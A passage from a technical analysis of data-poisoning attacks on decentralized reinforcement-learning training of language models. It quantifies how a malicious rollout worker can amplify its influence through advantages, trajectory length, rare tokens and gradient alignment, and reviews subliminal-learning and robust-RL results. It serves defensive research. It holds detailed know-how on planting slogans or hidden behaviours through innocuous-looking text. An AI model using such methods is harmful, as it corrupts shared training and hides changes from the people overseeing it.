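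They also measured the effect on a 7-billion-parameter model that was learning logic puzzles. When they updated the model only on tokens with a probability below 0.25, the probabilities of all tokens changed in nearly the same pattern as in a full update. The probabilities of tokens above 0.75 changed more in this test than when the researchers trained on those tokens alone. In a full update, slightly under half of the tokens with a probability above 0.75 and a positive advantage became more likely.

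A slogan that the model would almost never write gets close to the maximum push on every token. Unlikely tokens in honest trajectories get the same push, but an attacker can fill more of its text with them.

### The length of the text

Under a token-level loss like INTELLECT-2's, longer trajectories count for more. Huang and colleagues show what this does to the two sides of a group. If the right trajectories have an average length of $\bar T_+$, the wrong ones $\bar T_-$, and the group has $N$ tokens in total, the two sides have weights of

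$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{N}\,\bar T_+\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{N}\,\bar T_-.$$

The ceiling of one half no longer applies. If the only correct trajectory has 32,000 tokens and the 15 wrong ones have 1,000 each, the correct one contains 68% of the tokens and has a weight of 0.68 × 3.87, or 2.6. If all 16 were the same length, its weight would be 0.24. Its weight approaches 3.87 as its share of the group's tokens approaches 100%.

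INTELLECT-2 limited how far a long trajectory could move the policy by capping sequences at 32,000 tokens and penalizing answers that missed a target length. A right answer lost its whole reward of 1 if it missed the target by 3,333 tokens. With a target of 10,000, a right answer of 32,000 tokens would score −5.6, well below a wrong answer that hit the target. In a group with ordinary trajectories, it would have a negative advantage, and training would make it less likely. But the penalty is a much weaker limit on a worker that writes all 16 trajectories in a group, because the trainer subtracts the group's mean and any penalty they share cancels out.

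How much a worker gains by writing longer trajectories depends on how the trainer averages. If it averages the tokens in each group separately, making the whole group longer does not change its share. If it averages over all tokens in the batch, a longer group gets a larger share. For example, if honest trajectories average 6,000 tokens, a worker that submits 1% of the trajectories and writes 32,000 tokens in each supplies 5.1% of the tokens.

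Huang and colleagues propose averaging the right and wrong trajectories separately, then combining the two averages in proportion to the number of trajectories in each group. They designed this rule to make training more stable rather than more secure, but it also restores the ceiling of one half. It doesn't seem to reduce accuracy, since it gave the highest average accuracy at the end of training in three of their four combinations of model and dataset.

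### What the importance ratio corrects

INTELLECT-2's trainer recomputed the old probabilities, so every importance ratio started at 1, whatever the text. The gradient at the first update is therefore $A_i\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, with no correction for text that the worker chose instead of sampling.

A full correction would weight the text by the policy's probability of writing it, divided by the probability that its source would write it. Suppose a malicious worker always writes the same four-token slogan, and the policy gives each token a probability of 0.001. The policy would write the slogan with a probability of $10^{-12}$, so the correct weight would be $10^{-12}/1$, which would nearly remove the slogan from the update. The trainer can't calculate this weight because it has no record of how the worker chose the tokens.

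A malicious worker's greatest power is probably that it can choose tokens instead of sampling them from the policy. An honest worker samples a token with a probability of 0.001 about once in 1,000 tries. If a malicious worker submits 1% of the trajectories and always includes that token at a certain point, it submits about ten times as many examples of the token there as all the other workers combined. It can also place the token mostly in correct answers.

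The clip range only matters later in a batch. By the last of INTELLECT-2's eight updates, earlier ones may already have made the slogan more likely. Once a token's probability is more than 20% above its value at the start of the batch, trajectories with correct answers no longer raise it directly. The ratio between these two probabilities returns to 1 at the start of the next batch.

If each batch raised a token's probability by 20%, going from 0.001 to 0.5 would take about 35 batches. With DAPO's usual upper limit of 28%, it would take 26. It could take fewer, because a single update can overshoot the limit and clipping doesn't reverse the overshoot. Training on other tokens also changes the same parameters.

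For a wrong trajectory, INTELLECT-2's separate cap lets a token's ratio rise to 4 before the token stops contributing to the update. The largest multiplier for one token is therefore 4 × 3.87, or about 15.5, when the model is learning to avoid it, and 1.2 × 3.87, or about 4.6, when the model is learning to write it. The multiplier reaches 15.5 only if other updates in the same batch have already made the token four times as likely. Jaghouar and colleagues saw ratios of a hundred or much more before they added the cap.

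Taking more updates per batch makes the clip range more important for rare tokens. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) approximates the variance of a token's ratio after a small update as

$$\text{Var}(\rho)\approx\kappa^2(1-\pi)^2$$

where $\kappa$ depends on the size of the update. Rare tokens have more variable ratios and so leave the clip range more often. Measurements gave an exponent of 1.90 instead of 2, which is close. The paper concludes that rare tokens dominate training when the policy has barely moved since the start of the batch, and that common tokens take over when it has moved a lot. Reusing text for many updates may therefore weaken a slogan attack to some extent, while trainers that make only one update per batch get no protection from the clip range.

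If a trainer relies on probabilities that workers recorded, capping the ratio would at least limit the damage from a single false value. According to Hugging Face, the AReaL library has an optional cap of 5.

### Clipping the whole gradient

After adding up the contributions of a batch, the trainer may limit the length of the result. With a limit of $c$, it replaces the gradient $g$ with

$$g\cdot\min\Big(1,\frac{c}{\lVert g\rVert}\Big).$$

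Jaghouar and colleagues limited the gradient's length to $c=0.1$ to keep training stable. In their larger models, gradients grew steadily longer during training, often before the model collapsed, and limits between 0.05 and 0.1 delayed this growth. Unlike norm bounding, this limit shortens everyone's contribution by the same factor.

Suppose the trainer clips gradients to a maximum length of 0.1, and the honest trajectories in a batch add up to a gradient of length 0.3, while the malicious ones add up to 0.1 at a right angle to it. The total has a length of 0.316, so clipping multiplies both parts by 0.1/0.316, which is also about 0.316. The honest part shrinks to 0.095 and the malicious part to 0.032. If the malicious part had a length of 3 instead, clipping would shrink it to almost 0.1 and the honest part to 0.01. The step would be the same length as before, but almost entirely in the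 attacker's direction.

A trajectory worker can't easily make its part that large, because of the limits on advantage, length and token gradients, but it can gain by submitting trajectories whose gradients point the same way. Suppose 5 of the 512 trajectories in an update are malicious and every gradient has a length of 1. If the five malicious gradients point the same way, their sum has a length of 5. If the other 507 point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and their sum has a length of about 22.5, the square root of 507. The malicious part is then 22% as long as the honest part, even though the worker supplied only 1% of the trajectories. The real figure is likely to be lower, because honest gradients must have something in common for the model to learn. It also depends on which gradient directions a worker can produce with text.

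The trainer has every trajectory, so it could compute and limit each worker's gradient separately with some extra computation. INTELLECT-2's published recipe limits only the total gradient.

### Adam and the size of a step

Most language-model training uses an optimizer called Adam or a close relative. Kingma and Ba introduced it in *Adam* (2014). It keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square:

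$$m_t=\beta_1m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2.$$

After correcting both for having started at zero, it moves the parameter by

$$\Delta_t=\alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. If every gradient becomes 100 times larger, the top and bottom of the fraction both grow 100-fold and the step stays the same. Plain gradient descent would take a step 100 times as long.

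Each parameter therefore moves by roughly $\alpha$ at most. The exact limit depends on the order in which the gradients arrive. With the usual settings of $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, *Adam* gives a limit of $3.2\alpha$ for a parameter that suddenly receives a gradient after a long time without one. *DP-Muon* (2026) proves a limit for every possible sequence of gradients, which is $73\alpha$ with the same settings. Much of that is an allowance for the first few steps, and the same algebra gives about $7.3\alpha$ without it. *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (2024) shows that no step can exceed $\alpha$ if $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are equal.

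Adam doesn't divide this movement among workers in proportion to the trajectories they submit. Suppose that, for some parameter, honest trajectories produce gradients of random sign and size 0.0001, while malicious ones always add 0.000001. The malicious part moves the parameter by an average of only $0.01\alpha$ per step. The same malicious gradient moves a parameter that honest text never affects by the full $\alpha$, because Adam divides the gradient by its own usual size. Very small gradients are still harmless, because Adam also adds a tiny constant to the denominator. A worker with 1% of the trajectories may therefore determine nearly all of the movement in the few parameters that honest text rarely affects, such as those for rare words.

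Because Adam ignores overall scale, a clipping limit of 0.1 that shortened every gradient by the same factor would make no difference to Adam's steps. Clipping matters when one batch has a much longer gradient than the others, because without the limit that batch would dominate both of Adam's running averages for some time.

### A worker with 1% of the trajectories

INTELLECT-2's settings allow these limits to be combined. The trainer divided each batch of 4,096 trajectories among eight updates, with a learning rate of $3\times10^{-7}$ after a short warm-up. The published settings do not specify an optimizer, so the calculation assumes Adam with steps of at most $\alpha$. It also assumes that the trainer computes all rewards and advantages.

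A worker with 1% of the trajectories writes about 41 per batch, which is two or three whole groups, or five trajectories per update. Its share of the loss depends on what it can control:

- If it writes whole groups and half of each group is right, its trajectories have an average advantage of size 1. If a quarter of honest trajectories are right, theirs average 0.87. The worker then has 1.2% of the total weight.
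- If it instead has one trajectory in each of 41 shared groups, and each is the only right one, it has about 5%.
- If it writes whole groups of 32,000-token trajectories while others average 6,000, and the trainer averages over the whole batch, it has about 6%.

Unlikely words raise a worker's share further, but only for the tokens they occupy. A worker can therefore gain several times its fair share, but far less than a scaling factor of 100 would give it.

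The step size is a much tighter limit. The eight updates in a batch can move one parameter by at most 8 × $3\times10^{-7}$, or $2.4\times10^{-6}$, even if every worker is malicious. In the previous section's federated example, one client out of 100, also 1% of the total, moved a parameter from 0.50 to 0.53 in one round. The same change would take INTELLECT-2 at least 12,500 batches. At about 22 minutes per batch, that is more than six months.

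| | Federated client, no limit | Federated client, norm bound | Trajectory worker, INTELLECT-2's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated share | 1 of 100 clients | 1 of 100 clients | 41 of 4,096 trajectories |
| Scaling factor | Any | Any, but the server shortens the result | None |
| Largest change to one parameter per round or batch | Unlimited | 0.15 with a bound of 15, 0.03 with a bound of 3 | 0.0000024, from all workers together |
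| Rounds or batches that the attacker must take part in to reach the chosen model | 1 | 5 with a bound of 15, 23 with a bound of 3 | At least 12,500 |

The protection is weaker than it looks from these numbers, because a small change to every parameter can add up to a large change in behaviour. If all 32 billion parameters moved by $2.4\times10^{-6}$, the model would move a Euclidean distance of 0.43. The backdoored word-prediction model of Bagdasaryan and colleagues was only about 0.67 away from the original. Distances in models of such different sizes aren't really comparable, and a worker with 1% of the trajectories wouldn't control the direction of every parameter. Still, the limit mainly rules out large changes to a few parameters.

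Experiments also suggest that tiny parameter changes are enough to change a model's outputs. Blagoev and colleagues trained with Adam at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ and made one update per batch, so a parameter could move about eight times as far per batch as in INTELLECT-2. Their slogan appeared in almost all outputs after about 40 batches, when a typical parameter could have moved by at most 0.0008. With INTELLECT-2's settings, a parameter could move that far in about 330 batches, or five days.

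INTELLECT-2's own results support the same conclusion. Its training runs took two weeks in total, enough time for about 900 batches and a movement of at most 0.002 per parameter. The model got significantly better at its training tasks within that limit, so it could probably learn a slogan within it too.

### Limits on speed and limits on the final effect

The limits on advantage, length, token gradients, the ratio, the batch gradient and Adam's steps apply only to one batch or one update, so a patient attacker can take part again, as with norm bounding. Whether the attack eventually stalls depends on whether anything pushes the model back.

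Suppose a malicious worker submits trajectories containing a slogan that has no effect on the reward. Honest workers generate text with the current policy, so once the policy has begun to learn the slogan, their text contains it too. The slogan appears equally often in their right and wrong answers, so the positive and negative advantages cancel on average, and honest workers push the policy neither towards the slogan nor away from it. The malicious worker pushes towards it in every batch. Halving that worker's share slows this down, perhaps by a factor of two, but doesn't stop it. In federated learning, by contrast, honest clients train on their own data, which may contradict the backdoor.

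A behaviour that lowers the reward is different, because honest trajectories that contain it fail more often. A simplified model shows how strong this correction is. Suppose the policy makes one yes-or-no choice in each trajectory and shows the behaviour with probability $\pi$. The behaviour lowers the chance of success by $d$. The attacker writes a share $f$ of the trajectories in whole groups, with the behaviour in the right half and not in the wrong half. From the identity of Bay and Yearick, its push is $f/2$. The honest trajectories push back with a strength of about $(1-f)\,d\,\pi(1-\pi)/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their rewards. The two balance when

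$$\pi(1-\pi)=\frac{f\sigma}{2(1-f)d}.$$

With $f=0.01$ and half of the honest trajectories right, so that $\sigma=0.5$, the results are:

| Cost of the behaviour in success rate | Where its frequency stops rising |
|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | 1.3% |
| 5 percentage points | 5% |
| 2 percentage points | 15% |
| 1 percentage point or less | It doesn't stop |

The left side of the equation is never more than a quarter, so if the behaviour lowers performance by less than about one percentage point, the correction from honest scoring is too weak at every frequency. Real models make many connected choices, so the exact threshold means little. But the table suggests that honest scoring protects strongly against behaviour that clearly harms performance, and little or not at all against behaviour that barely affects the reward.

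The penalty for drifting away from a reference model is the other possible limit on the final effect. In the form Yang and colleagues give, it adds $\kappa(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta-1)$ to each token's multiplier, where $\kappa$ is now the penalty's weight and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's probability for the token. If the slogan has become far more likely than it was originally, this term is close to $-\kappa$. In INTELLECT-2, $\kappa$ was 0.001, so a slogan token with an advantage of 1 keeps a multiplier of 0.999.

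The penalty also applies to honest trajectories. In the same yes-or-no model, it pulls the policy back toward the reference policy with an average strength of $\kappa(\pi-\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which can't exceed $\kappa$. To stop a neutral slogan, $\kappa$ would have to be larger than $f/2$. That threshold is 0.005 for an attacker with 1% of the trajectories, five times the value in INTELLECT-2, and 0.125 for an attacker with 25%.

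Blagoev and colleagues tried penalties of 0.01 and 0.1 against an attacker with 25% of the trajectories, and both gave minimal protection at best. Both penalties were below the threshold of 0.125, though that threshold is only a rough guide here because the attacker shared its groups with honest workers. They also found that the penalty slowed learning when no attacker was present, so a much stronger one would be hard to justify.

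## Whether chosen data can imitate an arbitrary gradient

The previous section covered limits on how hard a worker can push the model in each batch, but the direction of the push matters too. A federated client can push in any direction because it can send any list of numbers, while a worker that sends text can push only in directions that some text produces. If those directions are too few, the worker may never reach the model it wants, however many batches it takes part in.

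### When data and gradients are equally powerful

For one class of simple models, an attacker can do as much with invented data as with invented gradients. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved this for personalized federated learning, in which each user $i$ has a model $\theta_i$ of its own and a server keeps a shared model $\theta$. Training looks for the values that minimize

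$$\sum_i\Big(L_i(\theta_i,D_i)+\lambda\lVert\theta-\theta_i\rVert^2\Big).$$

Here $L_i$ measures how badly the user's model $\theta_i$ fits the user's data $D_i$, and the second term pulls $\theta_i$ and the shared model $\theta$ together with strength $\lambda$. At every step, each user sends the gradient of the second term with respect to $\theta$, and the server adds up these gradients and uses the sum to update $\theta$.

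Suppose a malicious user wants the shared model to end up at $X$. It can send false gradients, or it can follow all the rules and invent its dataset. The theorem has four conditions:

- Every loss $L_i$ is convex, which means it is bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys where training could get stuck.
- The learner can recover a user's model. If a user labels enough examples with some model, its own $\theta_i$ very probably ends up as close to that model as anyone likes, whatever data the other users have.
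- The false gradients converge, so they settle down to a fixed value as training goes on.
- The learning rate is constant.

Under these conditions, a gradient attack can take the shared model to $X$ if and only if, for every $\delta>0$, some dataset takes it to within $\delta$ of $X$. The proof also works for penalties that grow with the distance instead of its square.

The proof uses a third kind of attack, the model attack, in which the malicious user fixes its own $\theta_i$ at a chosen value and otherwise follows the rules. Suppose, for example, that each model has a single parameter, $\lambda=1$, and ten honest users have so much data that their own models stay at 0. The attacker wants the shared model to be 5. When it is at 5, each honest user sends a gradient of 2 × (5 − 0) = 10, and together they send 100, which pulls the shared model back towards 0. A gradient attacker can hold it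 at 5 by sending −100. A model attacker gets the same result by fixing its own model at 55, because 2 × (5 − 55) = −100. The shared model is then the average of ten zeros and one 55, which is 5.

To turn this into data poisoning, the attacker invents examples that a model of 55 would produce. With only a few examples, the penalty still pulls the attacker's own model towards the shared one. If every invented example adds $(\theta_i-55)^2$ to the attacker's loss, the results are:

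| Invented examples | Attacker's own model | Shared model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.8 | 2.62 |
| 10 | 50.4 | 4.58 |
| 100 | 54.5 | 4.95 |
| 1,000 | 54.95 | 4.995 |

The shared model never quite reaches 5, and getting closer always takes more examples. The proof needs unlimited data at this step, so a server that limits the size of each user's dataset weakens the equivalence.

An attacker can sometimes use more extreme examples instead of a larger number of them. In the same case, a single invented example with a value of 105 would bring the shared model to exactly 5. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that one example is always enough for linear regression with the squared penalty. However, the size of its input has to grow in proportion to the number of users, and its label in proportion to the square of that number, so a basic check for outliers could catch it.

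In another test, on handwritten digits, ten honest users had 6,000 images each, and the attacker wanted the model to read every digit as the next one, with 9 becoming 0. The attack succeeded completely with 2,000 invented images, which included pixel values outside the normal range. An attack with valid pixel values worked equally well but needed many more images. Even the gradient attack failed when the penalty grew with plain distance, which limits the length of each user's gradient to $\lambda$. The equivalence therefore doesn't mean that either attack always works.

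The theorem compares only the final result of training, not the time taken to reach it. Model replacement takes one round, while a data poisoner may have to wait for training to converge.

Data poisoning may also do less damage than arbitrary messages to performance on new examples. For algorithms designed to tolerate malicious workers, earlier work had found similar optimization guarantees under both threats. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) instead examines these algorithms' stability, which measures how much the result can change when one training example is replaced. Less stable algorithms have weaker guarantees on new data. If $f$ is the contaminated share of workers, data poisoning worsens stability by an amount proportional to $f/(1-f)$, and arbitrary messages by an amount proportional to at least $\sqrt{f/(1-2f)}$. For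 $f=0.01$ these expressions are 0.010 and 0.101. The proofs leave out constant factors, so the actual gap at 1% may not be tenfold.

### The set of reachable gradients

Deep networks have non-convex losses and don't meet the recovery condition, so Farhadkhani and colleagues could apply their theory only to a network's last layer, with the other layers fixed.

Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, tested whole networks. In their framework, participants send messages at every training step, and a message is either a gradient or a training example from which the trainer computes the gradient. A federated client sends the first kind and a trajectory worker the second. If $F$ is the set of examples that the trainer accepts, a single example can produce only the gradients in

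$$\{\nabla_\theta L(x,y) : (x,y)\in F\}\subseteq\mathbb{R}^d,$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters. Mathematicians call this set the image of the gradient operator.

Suppose a model with two parameters predicts $\theta\cdot x$ and the loss is half the squared error, so the gradient is the error times the input, $(\theta\cdot x-y)\,x$. If the entries of the input can be any numbers, every gradient is reachable. If both entries have to be between 0 and 1, like the brightness of a pixel, the two entries of the gradient can't have opposite signs, so no single example produces (1, −1). Two examples can produce it together, because the gradients from an input of (1, 0) with an error of 1 and an input of (0, 1) with an error of −1 add up to (1, −1).

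The main experiments used CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 numbers each, and a convolutional network with 1.6 million parameters. The gradient of one image can therefore vary in at most 3,072 independent ways. By this count alone, an attacker would need at least 521 images to cover every direction, and the network's structure may restrict the possible gradients further.

### The CIFAR-10 experiments

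Earlier comparisons usually let gradient attackers adapt at every step, while data poisoners prepared their examples once. Bouaziz and colleagues let both make new messages at every step, knowing the current weights, the optimizer and the aggregation rule. Neither attacker could see the honest messages in the batch, but each had its own sample of similar images. A malicious trajectory worker can adapt in the same way.

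The attackers wanted to ruin the model or at least slow its training, and they used three known gradient attacks. Gradient Ascent reverses the average gradient so that training makes the model worse. Orthogonal Gradient makes the average perpendicular to the honest direction so that training stalls. Little is Enough shifts the average by an amount chosen relative to the spread of honest gradients, so that filters don't detect the change. For the data versions, the attacker searched for images whose gradients had the same effect. Privacy researchers use a similar search to reconstruct someone's training images from a gradient. They know a solution exists because real images produced the gradient, but an attacker who starts from an invented gradient can't be sure that one does.

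The network trained for 50 epochs with either plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or Adam. The trainer averaged all messages or, in some of the SGD runs, used MultiKrum, a variant of Krum that averages the messages closest to one another. The contaminated share of messages ranged from 1% to 48%, and each setting had four runs. The table gives the best validation accuracy where the paper reports it. Chance accuracy is 10%, and the unattacked network reached 67.1% with Adam.

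| Setting | Contaminated share | Attackers send gradients | Attackers send images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, average, Little is Enough | 1% | 10.2% | Three of four runs diverged |
| SGD, average, the other two attacks | 1% | 10.1–10.2% | A slight slowdown at most |
| SGD, MultiKrum set to tolerate 10%, Little is Enough | 5% | 15.0% | Drastic loss of accuracy |
| Adam, average, all three attacks | 1% | 9.9–10.2% | 66.3–66.4% |
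| Adam, average, all three attacks | 20% | 10.0–10.2% | 61.2–62.5% |

With plain averaging, every gradient attack kept the network's accuracy at chance, at every level of contamination and with both optimizers. The image attacks failed far more often, but with SGD the best of them did as much damage as a gradient attack. Bouaziz and colleagues describe this as the first data poisoning attack to reduce a neural network's accuracy to chance.

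MultiKrum protected well against images made for the two simpler attacks, accepting fewer than one in a thousand of them at a contaminated share of 5%. At the same share, it accepted 91% of the images made for Little is Enough. At a share of 1%, it accepted 92% of the Little is Enough images, but there were too few of them to ruin the model.

Adam prevented the convolutional network from collapsing under the image attacks, but the attacks still slowed its training. Without an attack, the network reached its best accuracy in epoch 4. With a contaminated share of 20%, it took between 17 and 34 epochs and ended about five percentage points lower. A small vision transformer trained with Adam was also harder to attack than the convolutional network trained with SGD, but two of the image attacks reduced its accuracy to chance when the contaminated share was high enough.

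The attack was strongest when pixels could have any value, weaker when the values had to be valid, and weakest when each image had to stay very close to a real one. One would expect this if a smaller set of allowed examples leaves fewer useful gradients.

The results with Adam are probably the most relevant to language models. They suggest restricting an attacker to data gives real protection against sabotage. The protection may be weaker than it looks, because the search for images targeted the direction of the gradient rather than the step Adam computes from it.

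### The sign that a reward rule fixes

In the image experiments, attackers chose both the image and its label, so they could label a cat as a dog. A trajectory worker can't mislabel its data this way if the trainer computes the reward. It can submit text that passes or text that fails, but training makes passing text more likely and failing text less likely. The previous section gave the gradient of a whole group as $\sigma(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$, where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are averages over the right and wrong trajectories. A worker that writes the whole group chooses what goes into each average, but it can't get a wrong trajectory counted as right, or a right one counted as wrong.

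Suppose the policy answers 17 × 6 with a single token, which is 102 with probability 0.2, 92 with probability 0.5 and 112 with probability 0.3. If half of a group is 102s and the other half is 92s, the update raises the score of 102, lowers the score of 92 by the same amount and leaves the score of 112 unchanged. No group can lower the score of 102 or raise the score of a wrong answer. If a model stored a separate score for every complete answer, a malicious worker therefore couldn't reduce the success rate on its own prompt. It could only influence which mistakes remain. For example, if it always submitted 92 as the wrong answer, 112 would gradually become the more common mistake.

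A real language model uses the same parameters for all prompts and answers, so an update on one prompt can make the model worse at another. As with the slogan earlier, the worker can choose whether training encourages or discourages anything that the rule doesn't check. It can even discourage a good habit, for example by including careful arithmetic checks only in trajectories that end in a wrong answer. Honest workers' trajectories would counteract this to the extent that checking helps them pass. If the trainer accepts rewards or advantages that workers report, a worker can choose the sign of the update directly.

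Two other restrictions apply to text. The trainer's rule assigns the prompts, so a worker can't choose the ones that best suit its purpose. Text also consists of discrete tokens, which a worker can't change by small amounts as the image attackers did with pixels, so their search method doesn't carry over directly. The number of possible texts is still enormous, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ texts of only ten tokens. It's unclear how much the discreteness of tokens would hinder a determined attacker.

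### Whether a behaviour needs particular parameters

An attacker that wants a certain behaviour may not need to imitate any particular gradient, because different parameters can produce the same behaviour. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes a network's parameters but not what it computes. A layer of 512 neurons has more than $10^{1{,}100}$ such orderings. Farhadkhani and colleagues give this symmetry as a reason why their theorem doesn't cover deep networks, where a user's "preferred model" isn't a single point in parameter space. They add that one could instead define the preferred model by the function it computes.

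Let $B$ be a measure of the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a slogan. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, derive how much one GRPO step changes such a measure, to a first approximation:

$$\Delta B\approx\eta\sum_i A_i\,k(o_i),\qquad k(o)=\nabla_\theta B\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $k(o)$ measures whether making the text $o$ more likely also strengthens the behaviour. A worker would have to match 32 billion numbers to copy a gradient for a 32-billion-parameter model, but it only needs right answers with positive $k$ or wrong answers with negative $k$ to strengthen a behaviour. The formula assumes plain gradient steps and describes only the first step, so it is a rough guide to a long run with Adam.

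If the behaviour is a slogan, text that contains the slogan has a positive $k$. A trainer could filter out such text, and the worker would then need text that looks innocent but still has the right effect.

### Innocuous text that changes a model

Such text exists, at least for supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate every example. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. The student started from the same weights as the teacher and never saw the instruction about owls, but it often came to prefer owls too.

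Later studies disagree about how robust this effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) found that it disappeared when training updated all of a model's parameters instead of a small LoRA adapter. The effect also depended on context. In one test, a student model mentioned wolves 50% of the time with the system prompt used in its training and 13% of the time without it.

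*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) showed that the first of these findings depends on the amount of data. With 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a fully trained student named cats as its favourite animal only 3% of the time, against 87% for a student with the smallest possible adapter. With 500,000 different lists, the fully trained student also acquired a strong preference for cats. Repeating a small dataset many times didn't have the same effect. The results also settle much of a dispute about optimizers, because plain SGD transferred the preference too, given enough different examples.

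The shared starting weights matter because the signal usually isn't in the meaning of the text. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that the teacher's instruction acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference reached the student. A different model represents the same preference differently, so the same numbers usually have little effect on it. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that paraphrasing the text or shuffling the numbers also destroys the signal. A malicious trajectory worker automatically meets the shared-weights condition.

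An attacker may need only to select existing data. Feng and colleagues also tested a method that selects from existing pairs of answers in which people have marked one answer as better. It keeps the pairs whose better answer gains the most probability, relative to the worse one, when the model is told to love owls. Students trained on these pairs came to prefer owls. This attacker doesn't control which answer is marked as better, just as a trajectory worker doesn't control the reward. A worker could similarly generate many honest trajectories and submit only some of them, and no single trajectory would look wrong.

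More complicated behaviour can also transfer, but plain text often isn't enough. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on 11,000 of its answers to unrelated questions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27% to 60%. When the teacher had instead learned to predict the outputs of a small random network, the student learned only the format of the answers from the teacher's text. It learned part of the skill when it was also given the teacher's probabilities for 32 possible tokens at each position. Students also picked up part of a backdoor and a tendency to cheat at chess from number lists, again mainly when given these probabilities. A worker that sends only text doesn't provide its probabilities, and a trainer that recomputes probabilities uses its own instead of the worker's.

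The evidence from reinforcement learning concerns biased scores rather than chosen text. Kim and Choi had two small student models write lists of numbers or invented words, and trained them with GRPO on scores from a judge model that preferred a certain animal. The preference reached the student in 18 of 46 valid combinations of model, judge, text type and animals, and it disappeared when they removed the part of the score that differed between judges. The effects were small and changed which animals the student named in only two combinations. This supports the idea that innocuous text can have a non-zero $k$ under GRPO. But the judge controlled the scores and the student wrote its own text, whereas a malicious worker writes the text and a fixed rule scores it.

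In most of the supervised experiments, all the training data also came from the biased teacher or from the selection. A worker with 1% of the trajectories in INTELLECT-2 would have supplied about 37,000 of them in two weeks, mixed with 99 times as many from others. That is closer to the 25,800 lists that barely affected a fully trained student than to the 500,000 that affected it strongly. The comparison is loose, because a trajectory can be thousands of tokens long and a list of ten numbers is only a few dozen. Hidden signals are probably slow for a lone worker to use and more of a concern if one attacker controls a large share of the network.

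## Guarantees when a share of the trajectories is corrupted

An experiment measures the damage from one attack, but a cleverer attack might do more. A theorem can cover every attack that follows a given set of rules. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) proved three such theorems in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* for a learner when an attacker controls a share $f$ of its training episodes.

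### The contamination model

In reinforcement learning, a learner in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a next state. One run is an episode. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and an episode is a trajectory. Each step of delay usually multiplies a reward by a fixed factor below 1, called the discount. The horizon, $H = 1/(1-\text{discount})$, is roughly the number of steps that matter. With a discount of 0.99, $H$ is 100, and a policy that earns 1 at every step has a value of 100.

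The attacker works under these rules:

- It knows the environment, the learning algorithm and everything that has happened so far.
- At every step it sees the action, the reward and the next state. It can then replace the reward with any number and the next state with any other state.
- It can do this in at most $fK$ of $K$ episodes, and it can pick them as training goes on.

Most earlier work assumed an attacker that commits to its changes before an episode starts. The proofs cover text invented by a malicious trajectory worker, because the attacker in them can also replace the state and action that the learner trains on. The rules might seem to exclude this worker, since it writes every token and so changes the actions.

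Let $V^*$ be the value of the best policy and $V$ the value of the policy that the learner ends up with. The results limit the lost reward, $V^*-V$:

| Learner | Corrupted rewards | Lost reward | For $f$ = 1%, without the constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any algorithm | Any, even honest ones | At least $fH/2$ in some environment, with probability 1/4 or more | 0.01 |
| Natural policy gradient | Between 0 and 1 | At most order $\sqrt f$ | 0.10 |
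| Filtered Policy Gradient | Any size | At most order $f^{1/4}$ | 0.32 |

The second result's guaranteed loss halves when contamination falls to a quarter of its original level, while the third's halves only when it falls to a sixteenth. These guarantees are far from the lower bound in the first row, and Zhang and colleagues leave open what the best possible guarantee is.

### Two environments that look the same

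The lower bound comes from two simple environments. In each, the learner chooses once between two actions and then stays forever in either a good state, with reward 1 at every step, or a bad state, with reward 0. The second action leads to the good state half the time in both environments. The first action leads there with probability $(1-f)/2$ in environment 1 and $(1+f)/2$ in environment 2. With $f = 0.01$, these are 49.5% and 50.5%, so the first action is worse than the second in environment 1 and better in environment 2.

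Suppose the learner is in environment 1. In about one episode out of 100, after the first action has led to the bad state, the attacker changes the result to the good state. The data then look exactly like data from environment 2, so the learner can only guess which one it is in. A wrong guess loses $fH/2$ in reward, which is 0.5 out of about 50 when $H = 100$. The attacker stays within its budget at least half the time, and the learner then guesses wrong half the time in one of the environments, which gives the probability of 1/4. More data doesn't help, because the attacker's budget grows with the number of episodes.

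This attacker chooses which episodes to corrupt after seeing their outcomes. A worker in a rollout network can rewrite only its own trajectories, so it can't pick out other workers' failed episodes. The proof shows that an attacker who can't choose episodes by outcome needs a share of $2f/(1+f)$, nearly twice as much, to make the same two environments indistinguishable.

### When corrupted rewards are bounded

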